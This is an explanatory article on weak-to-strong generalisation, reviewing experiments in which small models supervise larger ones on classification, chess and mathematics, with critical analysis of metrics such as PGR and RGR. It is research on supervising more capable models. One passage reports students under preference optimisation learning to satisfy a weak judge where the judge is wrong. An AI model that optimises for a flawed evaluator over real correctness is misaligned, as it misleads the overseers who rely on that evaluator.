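# Weak-to-strong generalisation in reasoning, mathematics, search and agents

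## What does it mean for a weak model to bring out a strong model's abilities?

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the machine-learning finding that a capable model trained on the outputs of a less capable one can become better than the model it learned from. The less capable model is called the weak supervisor, or weak teacher, and the more capable one is called the strong student. Early experiments mostly used tasks with a short list of possible answers. Mathematics, programming, guided search and the work of AI agents, which act over many steps, are harder cases because the weak model has to supply a piece of work instead of a label.

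Researchers study this question because people may be unable to supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new code that even experts would struggle to understand. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same concern at a time when models already write vast quantities of code. Testing the problem directly would require a model more capable than its human supervisors and an independent way to check its work. An easier experiment uses a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the future system,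 on tasks where the experimenters have the correct answers.

Training a strong model on a weak model's labels rewards it for reproducing them, errors included, and a perfect imitator would be exactly as good as its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why the strong model might still do better. A large model has already learned a great deal from its training text. One that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to indicate the task. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it learned earlier rather than teaching it a new one. If elicitation is the right account, a gain under weak supervision is evidence about the student at least as much as about the supervisor.

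### Three models and one fraction

Most later work follows the experimental design of Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They split a dataset in half and trained a small model on the first half with the correct labels. Its test score is the weak floor. The small model then labelled the second half, and they trained a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a second copy of the large model on the correct labels, and its test score is the strong ceiling.

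The experiment therefore uses correct answers to train the weak supervisor and to set the ceiling, but not to train the student. On the language tasks, the researchers even used agreement with weak labels to decide when to stop training. They did consult correct answers many times while developing their methods, and they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard.

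The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. In a small image-recognition experiment in the same paper, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier built on DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. It reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. A student built on a larger version of DINO reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. The larger student is more accurate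 but has a lower PGR, because its accuracy with correct labels rose more than its accuracy with AlexNet's. PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, and is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is.

PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor, and it loses its meaning when the supervisor outscores the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out. Its starting point is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the supervisor contributed. PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score, but a large pretrained model may already score well above that before it is trained on any weak labels.

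*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The weak teacher, the 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2, averaged 43.1% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The student, the 13-billion-parameter version, scored 73.8% with no further training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. The standard formula gives the student trained on the teacher's labels a PGR of 83%, but it would give the untrained student 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's untrained score, and by that measure the weak labels recovered 12% of the gap.

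The same paper shows that the student could learn more from the teacher's labels once they were filtered. A small network used the teacher's internal activations to estimate which labels were correct, and kept only those most likely to be. The student then reached 80.9%, a recovery of 96%. The method did rely on some verified information, because the small network was trained on correct answers from a different benchmark.

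*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) suggests also comparing the weakly supervised model with the same strong model trained directly on the available correct labels. If the directly trained model does better, using a weak supervisor was not worthwhile.

### The 2023 results on language tasks and chess

Burns and colleagues used base models (models that have only been pretrained) from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on ethics, common sense, inference, sentiment and similar topics. The researchers converted every task to yes-or-no questions, so random guessing scores 50%.

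Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. PGR stayed above 20% even when the supervisor was very small and the student very large, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with supervisor size, as expected, but also with student size. The second trend is encouraging for the supervision problem because it means a widening gap did not by itself make weak labels less useful.

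Chess puzzles gave the opposite result. The student saw the moves leading to the puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor had trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. PGR could pass 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Training on the weak labels had hidden an ability the model already had, probably from the chess games in its pretraining data. In a third setting, where models predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was only about 10%.

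Weak supervision worked on chess when the gap between supervisor and student was small but not when it was large, so the researchers tried crossing the gap in stages, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, which in turn labels new puzzles for the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had under direct supervision. On the language tasks, bootstrapping brought only small gains in preliminary trials.

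There a different device worked better. The auxiliary confidence loss changes the target that the student trains toward:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction f(x) departs from a target. The first target is the weak label f_w(x), a probability, and the second is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 0.3. With α, the weight on the second target, at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's prediction moves slightly up, away from the weak label. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, and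 set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch came out as "yes".

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. Weak-to-strong generalisation appeared on all 21 datasets where there was room for it. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, which is weak statistical evidence (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test). The original experiments had also found little effect for pairs in this size range.

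Weak-to-strong generalisation seems to depend heavily on the student being bad at copying its supervisor's errors. In the original experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of these errors than smaller ones did. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by writing the weak label into the question, average PGR dropped to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss. They warn that their results may make the approach look better than it is, because future models will have read enormous amounts of human text and may find human errors very easy to copy. The pretraining data also probably contained material close to many of the test questions, which would make the abilities unusually easy to bring out.

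### Why a worked solution is not a label

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) includes a school problem in which Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. Asked how many roommates John has, the weak model added ten and five and answered 15. Its addition was correct, but it had ignored the word "twice".

A solution can go wrong at any line, and the error carries into later lines, whereas a yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one way. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Guessing is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no task but almost never when the answer could be any number, so a weak supervisor may offer very few correct examples on hard problems. The final answer also doesn't show which steps are sound, since a solution can reach the right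 number by bad reasoning or contain four sound steps and a slip in the fifth. Yang and colleagues found that simply training on weak solutions, which had been enough for classification, was inadequate for hard mathematics.

The confidence loss does not carry over directly to written solutions. It needs a short list of classes to round to, and written solutions have no such list, since two correct proofs may have hardly a sentence in common. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the step that balances "yes" against "no" is practical only with a few classes. Another obstacle is that language models process text in fragments called tokens, and different model families split words differently, so the weak model's probabilities do not line up with the student's.

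Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, got around the mismatch by computing a probability for each whole word and dividing it among the student's tokens. This let them test the loss on both kinds of task, with five weak teachers of roughly a billion parameters and students of about seven billion. On yes-or-no science questions, the loss raised PGR for every teacher, in one case from 0.54 to 0.71. On a generation task, where the model extracts details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, it lowered PGR for four of the five. The second result is noisy because the floor and ceiling scores were less than 0.1 apart, so small differences in score produced large changes in PGR. Without the loss, results for the one teacher that seemed to benefit also varied widely from run to run. These results suggest that the benefit disappeared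 on the generation task, but they don't show that the loss does harm. Extracting names is also very different from proving theorems, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

### How models learn from solutions

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce example outputs token by token, including the chain of thought. If the examples come from a weak teacher, the student practises continuing the teacher's text, but at test time it has to continue its own, which may look quite different. On-policy methods avoid this mismatch by using text or actions that the student has just produced.

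Direct preference optimisation works on pairs: a better solution y_c and a worse one y_r to the same problem. It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where p is the probability that the student assigns to a solution, p_ref the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. Training makes the better solution more likely relative to the worse one, compared with where the model began. Nothing in the formula checks that the "better" solution is correct. That judgement comes from whoever or whatever built the pairs, and it may be a weak model's.

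In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an external program checks the model's own attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, combine such rewards with guidance from a weak teacher. In a set-up like theirs, the student could improve without a teacher, so the results should be compared with those of the same reinforcement learning without the teacher. Verified rewards are also not always available. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observe that good reward signals become harder to construct as models grow more capable.

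Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, helps to distinguish elicitation from teaching. If a model solves a given problem on 20% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If weak supervision raises pass@1 to 60% but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, the student has probably learned to solve more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. Pass@k is less informative when answers are easy to guess, because enough attempts will include a correct one by luck.

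### What a weak model can supply

In reasoning, search and agent tasks, experimenters have drawn on weak models for several kinds of help:

- worked solutions, which the student trains on much as it would on labels;
- long reasoning traces, including some that end in a wrong answer;
- scores or probabilities that steer a larger model's search for an answer while it runs;
- the policy shift, meaning the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model's output probabilities, measured against the same model before it;
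- checks and criticism of work that the stronger model has done;
- trajectories, the full records of an agent's observations and actions in its attempts at a task, failed attempts among them;
- plans or instructions for a larger model to carry out.

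## What happens when a strong model is trained on a weak model's worked solutions?

Training a strong student on all of a weak teacher's worked solutions usually brings some gain, but on competition problems it can leave the student no better than its teacher. Removing doubtful solutions first helps a great deal, and so does replacing the teacher's solutions with the student's own. Using the student's own solutions, however, makes it harder to tell what the teacher contributed.

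### Training on everything the teacher wrote

Yang and colleagues ran the first test on mathematics. Their student was Meta's open model Llama2-70b, released in 2023, and its teachers were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The researchers split the problems in half, as in the OpenAI experiments, so correct answers could influence the student's training only through what the teacher had learned from its own half.

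Gemma-2b scored 25.2% on GSM8K, and Llama2-70b scored 29.0% after training on all of Gemma-2b's solutions. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was 8%, which implies that Llama2-70b would have scored about 72% if trained on correct solutions. On MATH, Llama2-70b scored 10.0% and Gemma-2b scored 11.6%, so the student did no better than its teacher despite being 35 times larger. The difference was only 8 answers on a test of 500 problems and may be chance. Llama2-70b's ceiling with correct solutions was near 18%, so it had plenty of room to improve.

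The teacher's errors seem to have been the main obstacle. The student scored 15.6% when the researchers trained it on only the 644 MATH solutions in which Gemma-2b had reached the correct answer, about a tenth of the data. Selecting those solutions requires an answer key, so this was a diagnostic test that can't be used as a training method where the answers are unknown.

### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

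Yang and colleagues filtered the training questions without an answer key. They put four of the weak model's solutions, picked at random and unchecked, into the strong model's prompt as examples and had it solve every training question. They then kept only the questions on which the two models reached the same final answer. An open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so two different models that both get it wrong will rarely give the same one. The filter would be far weaker on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

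When Gemma-2b was the teacher on GSM8K, 88% of the answers that survived the filter were correct, although Gemma-2b gets only about a quarter of such problems right. The reasoning was less reliable. The researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample of the surviving solutions step by step, and it found no errors in 73% of the teacher's solutions, so roughly one correct answer in six came with faulty reasoning.

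For each surviving question there were now two solutions to train on, the teacher's and the strong model's own. These are the student's GSM8K scores, in per cent, after one round of training on different selections:

| Training data | Gemma-2b as teacher | Llama2-7b as teacher | Mistral-7b as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teacher's own score* | 25.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 |
| All the teacher's solutions | 29.0 | 42.4 | 61.3 |
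| Teacher's solutions, where both models agree | 42.9 | 53.7 | 66.0 |
| Teacher's solutions, correct answers only | 46.4 | 54.2 | 67.6 |
| All the student's own solutions | 58.6 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Student's own solutions, where both models agree | 59.2 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Student's own solutions, correct answers only | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 |

Agreement is a good substitute for an answer key when the student trains on the teacher's solutions. It added 14 points with Gemma-2b and came within four points of the answer key's result in all three cases. But the student learned much more from its own solutions. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, training on all the student's solutions without a filter gave 58.6%, and checking them against the teacher's answers added only 0.6 points. The teacher's solutions were as useful as the student's only when the teacher was Mistral-7b, which was already a fairly good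 solver.

GPT-4o judged 74% of the student's filtered solutions free of errors, barely more than the 73% for Gemma-2b's. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write anyway. If so, this is the advantage that on-policy training is meant to provide.

The GSM8K experiment had a second round. Two students, one trained on the teacher's solutions and the other on the strong model's own, each solved the questions again, and the answers on which they agreed became the new training data. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the best resulting model scored 60.1%, and it came from the student trained on the strong model's own solutions.

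### What four examples achieve without any training

The strong model wrote those solutions after seeing four of Gemma-2b's. Without examples, Llama2-70b scored 18.4% on GSM8K, even when told to think step by step. With four examples from Gemma-2b in the prompt, it scored 56.5% without any fine-tuning. The best first-stage model scored about 42 points higher than Llama2-70b did without examples or fine-tuning, and the four examples account for 38 of those points.

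Most of these examples were probably wrong. If Gemma-2b does as well on the training questions as on the test, four solutions picked at random will contain one correct answer on average. Llama2-70b probably learned from them to write out the steps and finish with a single number, rather than how to do arithmetic. That would be elicitation, and it may not require a weak model, since a person could write four examples in a few minutes. Yang and colleagues did not compare Gemma-2b's examples with examples from another source, so their results don't show whether the weak model was needed.

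With four more carefully chosen examples, prompting alone reached 64.1%. Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions from this better prompt raised the score only to 64.8%. The paper does not resolve how to find good examples without an answer key.

### Learning from the teacher's mistakes

The second stage uses the solutions that the filter rejected. It starts from the student trained on both kinds of solution. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, this student scored 56.0%, lower than the best first-stage model, but its attempts were more varied. Given ten tries, it solved 85% of the test problems at least once, compared with 80% for the model trained only on the strong model's own solutions.

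The researchers sampled ten solutions from this student for every training question. They treated an answer as correct if at least six solutions gave it, and dropped the question if none met that threshold. They then built pairs of solutions for preference optimisation, with the teacher's solution as one of the two in each pair.

In the problem about Bob's and John's roommates, the teacher overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15, while the student's usual answer was 25, which is right. One of the student's solutions ending in 25 becomes the better member of the pair and the teacher's solution the worse one, so training moves the student away from the teacher's mistake. If the teacher's answer matches the student's usual answer, the teacher's solution becomes the better one, and the worse one is a student solution with a different answer.

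With Gemma-2b as the teacher, direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised the student's score from 56.0% to 64.5%. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, the same procedure raised it from 62.6% to 66.2%. When the researchers instead took both solutions in every pair from the student, its score fell slightly from 62.6% to 62.4%, which suggests that the teacher's solutions mattered. Pairs taken only from the student contrast its common answers with its rarer ones, so they reinforce what it already tends to do.

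This is the paper's best evidence that the weak model contributes something beyond the prompt, but it rests on one comparison with one teacher. It is also unclear whether the wrong solutions had to come from a weak model, since any plausible mistakes from outside the student might have worked. The final 64.5% is only 0.4 points above the 64.1% that four better examples achieved without any training.

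### Smaller gains on harder problems

The two models rarely agreed on MATH. Of the 6,000 questions, 448 passed the filter with Gemma-2b as the teacher and 584 passed with Mistral-7b. This was too little data to train on, so Yang and colleagues added randomly chosen solutions that had failed the filter. After the first stage, the student scored 14% to 15% with every teacher.

Direct preference optimisation then lowered the score in all three cases. A variant called ORPO, which drops the frozen reference copy and also trains the model to imitate the better solution, raised the score to between 15% and 17%. That was one to three points above the first stage, or about five to fifteen more problems out of 500.

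After ORPO, the student did better than the strong ceiling on the two hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of how useful incorrect solutions can be. But the ceiling model had only been trained to imitate correct solutions. A fair comparison would have given it a second stage of preference training too. The result may owe as much to the training method as to the weak model's data.

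In preliminary tests with a newer student, Llama3-70b, examples in the prompt already brought out most of what the model could do on GSM8K and MATH, and further training helped little or did harm. The researchers therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems from several subjects, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the teacher. They did not train this teacher on correct solutions themselves, because Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions.

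Prompting no longer worked, as the student scored 8.6% with four of the teacher's solutions as examples, below the teacher's own 11.8%. Fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions gave 12.5%, and the full two-stage method gave 15.7%. On the 313-problem test, that is 39 correct answers for fine-tuning and 49 for the two-stage method. This difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

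### When filtering removes the hard questions

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, describe the problem with plain fine-tuning as overfitting, because a strong model can also fit its teacher's mistakes. Their filter needs only the weak model. They sample ten of its solutions to each question and keep the most common answer if its share reaches a threshold. The teachers were ready-made chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Deepseek 7B Chat, and the students were base models from the same families, with 70 and 67 billion parameters respectively.

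On GSM8K, plain fine-tuning recovered 51% of the performance gap for the Deepseek pair. The teacher scored 48.4%, the student 62.4% and the strong ceiling 75.7%. The Llama 3 student barely beat its teacher, scoring 75.2% against 74.8%, with a ceiling of 80.4%. Filtering raised the students' scores to 71.1% for Deepseek and 80.3% for Llama 3.

But a stricter filter can lower the student's score. On MATH, Llama 3 scored 34.4% when the threshold was 70%, but only 22.6% when the filter kept only unanimous answers, which is below its teacher's 23.8%. Answers that pass a strict filter are more often correct, but they belong to easier questions. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the surviving questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student therefore gets little practice at hard problems.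 It also gets fewer examples overall, and Shi and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

They remedied this by bringing back the discarded questions with new answers. The first-stage student was already better than its teacher, so they had it attempt each discarded question ten times, applied the confidence filter again and added the surviving answers to the training set. They then trained the original strong model afresh on the enlarged set. Llama 3 reached 81.5% on GSM8K and 35.2% on MATH, and Deepseek reached 72.9% and 21.8%. Without the second filter, adding the new answers left Llama 3's GSM8K score unchanged or slightly lower.

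Three of these four final scores are above the strong ceiling, with PGRs of 120% or more. These figures overstate the method's performance because each is the best result from a range of threshold settings, selected using the answers to the test problems. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, there were 24 settings. The Deepseek setting that had a PGR of 127% on 500 MATH problems had a PGR of 107% on 5,000.

There is also no score for the untrained students with a few examples in the prompt. This matters most for Llama 3, since Yang and colleagues found that prompting brought out most of Llama3-70b's ability on these two collections. Part of the gain from filtering may only make up for damage caused by training on the teacher's errors.

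Shi and colleagues also tested whether the written steps matter by repeating plain fine-tuning on GSM8K with answers but no chain of thought. The teacher scored 14.6%, the student 13.6% and the ceiling model 30.9%, so the student recovered none of the 16-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. They argue that written steps let a strong model tell sound reasoning from unsound and learn how to break a problem down, whereas a wrong answer without steps teaches it only something false.

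The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. In the matching run with chain of thought, plain fine-tuning beat the teacher by only 0.4 points, or about five problems, so the experiment compares a tiny gain with a small loss. Shi and colleagues also did not try bare answers with their filter, which produced most of the improvement when the steps were present. Experiments on long reasoning traces test more directly whether the steps can help even when the final answer is wrong.

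### Correcting the data instead of the model

Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations, then improve it with preference comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this process with unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and a second copy of it, trained to pick a correct solution over a poor one, supplied the comparisons. Both copies learned from correct solutions, but the strong model saw only their output.

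The tasks included GSM8K and BIRD, a benchmark that runs the database queries a model writes and checks whether they return the right result. In every setting, the student fine-tuned on weak demonstrations outperformed its supervisor but remained well below the same model trained on correct demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation should have closed some of the remaining gap, but it gave little or no improvement.

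Preference optimisation improved the same student when Ye and colleagues replaced the weak judge with one that consulted the correct answers. They trace the failure with the weak judge to β, a constant in the loss that controls how close the student stays to a frozen copy of itself. With a small β, the student moves far from this copy and learns to satisfy the weak judge even where the judge is wrong, and the student's accuracy falls. A large β prevents this, but it also prevents the large changes the student needs to unlearn errors from the demonstrations. With unreliable comparisons, only a narrow range of β values gave any benefit.

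Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the training data:

1. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak demonstrations.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write an alternative to each demonstration. The data is split in two, and a model trained on one half writes for the other, so it does not simply repeat the demonstration it learned from.
3. Ask the weak judge to compare the two versions, and replace the original where it prefers the alternative.
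4. Train the pretrained strong model again on the revised data, and repeat.

A mistaken comparison now does limited damage, because it adds one bad solution to a large dataset instead of directly changing the model. Each round also starts again from the pretrained model, so the new student can differ greatly from the last one. The judge is still necessary, as Ye and colleagues found that replacing demonstrations without any comparison feedback failed.

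In one series of runs on GSM8K, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy over successive rounds fell from 35.9% to 34.1% under preference optimisation but rose from 36.5% to 38.5% under label refinement. Label refinement also did better with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 70-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, where scores ranged from roughly 66% to 72%, and with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 70-billion-parameter student on BIRD, where they ranged from roughly 36% to 44%. The gains are a few points in each case. In a smaller study, people wrote and compared answers to general instructions under time pressure, and label refinement again beat preference optimisation.

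These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who gained 8.5 points from preference optimisation on GSM8K. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues judged the pairs by the strong student's own majority answer and dropped questions on which its confidence was low, so most of their judgements on GSM8K were likely correct. On MATH, the student's majority answer was much less reliable, and direct preference optimisation lowered every score, as the account by Ye and colleagues would predict.

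### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

All these methods end up relying more on the student and less on the teacher. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) choose between the two for each question. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, which they first adjust slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

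Lang and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions, with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student from the Qwen family. On science questions, the student scored 90.6%, compared with 88.1% after plain fine-tuning and 93.4% with correct labels. The gains on two other datasets were also about 2.5 points. Most of the benefit came from deciding which questions needed a weak label. When they removed that step and kept the adjustment, the improvement over plain fine-tuning vanished on one dataset.

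The estimator learns by comparing the strong model's answers with verified answers from another dataset. It generalised to other kinds of questions, including mathematics problems from GSM8K, so developers might be able to train it where answers are known and use it where they are not. Lang and colleagues did not train a student on worked solutions selected this way.

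## Can a weak model's long reasoning teach a stronger model, even when it is wrong?

Long chains of thought from a small model can improve a larger one considerably, and much of the gain remains when every final answer in the training data is wrong. But in the main experiment, the small models had already learned from correct answers. Part of the gain seems to come from the larger model learning to set out its work and finish with a readable answer.

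### Small teachers that had already learned to reason

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used teachers from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family that other researchers had already trained on MATH by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The students, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, had not had this training. Each teacher wrote one solution to every training question from the top three of MATH's five difficulty levels. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned students on all of these reasoning traces, only those with a correct final answer, or only those with a wrong one.

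Only the sorting needs an answer key, but correct answers also reached the student indirectly, through the rewards that had shaped its teacher.

The clearest case pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with the student Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the start, the teacher averaged 30.9% over five benchmarks and the student 30.7%. Training on all the teacher's traces raised the student's average to 45.6%. On MATH, the student rose from 60.2% to 71.2%, about the same as the 70.4% it reached when trained on LIMO, a set of high-quality solutions.

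In the other pairings, the "weak" teacher is often weaker only in size. The 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.5%, while the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 35.9% before training on the teacher's traces. Training on all of them raised the student's average to about 50%, roughly the same as the teacher's.

### Reasoning Gap Recovered

Yuan and colleagues measure success with a version of PGR called Reasoning Gap Recovered, or RGR. Its ceiling is the same student trained directly by reinforcement learning:

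$$\text{RGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak traces} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained by reinforcement learning} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 80.2% after reinforcement learning. When trained on only the teacher's correct traces instead, the student scored 79.0%, so its RGR is (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. The paper's abstract highlights this figure, but selecting the correct traces requires the answer key. Training on all the traces gave an RGR of 58%.

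Like PGR, RGR ignores the student's starting score. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on all the traces from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 32.2% on MATH, lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. RGR is still 41%, because 52.0% is well above the teacher's score. Measured from the student's own starting score, the recovery is −41%. Training on only this teacher's correct traces raised the student's score from 60.2% to 69.2%.

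The metric is also unstable when the ceiling is close to the teacher's score. For example, the 32-billion-parameter student has an RGR of 187.5% on MATH with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, because it beat the teacher by 3.0 points, whereas reinforcement learning would have put it 1.6 points ahead.

### What makes a good teacher?

A teacher's training mattered more than its size. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and 67.2% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher that, unlike the small one, had not been through reinforcement learning. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the large teacher scored 42.5% and the small one 27.5%, yet the student did better after learning from the small one. Among teachers without reinforcement learning, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters made no meaningful difference.

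Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy, but their comparison does not isolate reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the small teacher had also practised on MATH problems with verified answers, and the student then trained on problems from the same collection. Comparing teachers with similar accuracy on the training questions would have been more informative.

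Larger reasoning teachers brought diminishing returns. For the 32-billion-parameter student, moving from a 1.5- to a 7-billion-parameter teacher improved the MATH score by 11.4%, but moving from there to a 32-billion-parameter teacher added only 0.4%. The teachers' own scores also levelled off, rising from 59.0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 77.8% at 7 billion, but only to 80.6% at 14 billion. The student's plateau may therefore be due more to the teachers' small improvement than to a limit on how much supervision a student can use.

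Training the 7-billion-parameter student on correct traces also took about one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning, and the student scored 2.9% higher. The comparison seems to leave out the time already spent training the teacher with reinforcement learning. Someone who had to train the teacher first would save less time, though a small teacher takes much less time to train than a large student.

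### How useful are wrong traces?

These are the students' average scores over the five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Student and teacher size, in billions of parameters | Untrained | Wrong traces only | All traces | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, taught by 1.5 | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| 14, taught by 7 | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 32, taught by 14 | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

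Wrong traces produced most of the gain in every case, and correct traces always did best. The paper's text says that wrong traces alone beat the full set for the smallest student, but its table gives 43.8% for wrong traces and 45.6% for the full set. The individual benchmark scores match the table.

The order of those two results hardly matters, because it depends on four AMC problems. AMC has only 40 problems, with one answer sampled for each, and the student solved 17 after training on wrong traces and 21 after training on all traces. Without AMC, training on wrong traces would be slightly ahead, at 44.1% against 43.8%. The student's apparent win over reinforcement learning on AMC, 62.5% against 57.5%, is a difference of two problems.

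A reasoning trace that reaches a wrong answer can still contain a lot of correct reasoning. In one problem, the task was to find the last digit of the number of ways to build a certain kind of sequence of sets. The teacher correctly reduced this to finding the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but it wrongly took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5. Its final answer was therefore 0, when the correct answer was 5. Before training, the student counted the sequences wrongly from the start, but after training it followed the teacher's method without making the teacher's arithmetic error.

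Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, guessing would score 25%. The untrained 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.1%, so it must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. Training on wrong traces raised its score to 35.9%. The three untrained students differed greatly in size but all scored between 60% and 62% on MATH, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability limited the larger ones' scores. A few worked examples in the prompt might have fixed much of this, as they did for Yang and colleagues' student on GSM8K, but the paper does not include that comparison.

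### Evidence that the student already had the ability

A larger experiment supports the idea that wrong traces mostly bring out existing ability. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong traces were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained model.

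Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter student got about 13% of the training questions right. After training on wrong solutions to those questions, it got 34.6% right, so it had not simply learned the wrong answers. Training on correct solutions instead gave 36.4%.

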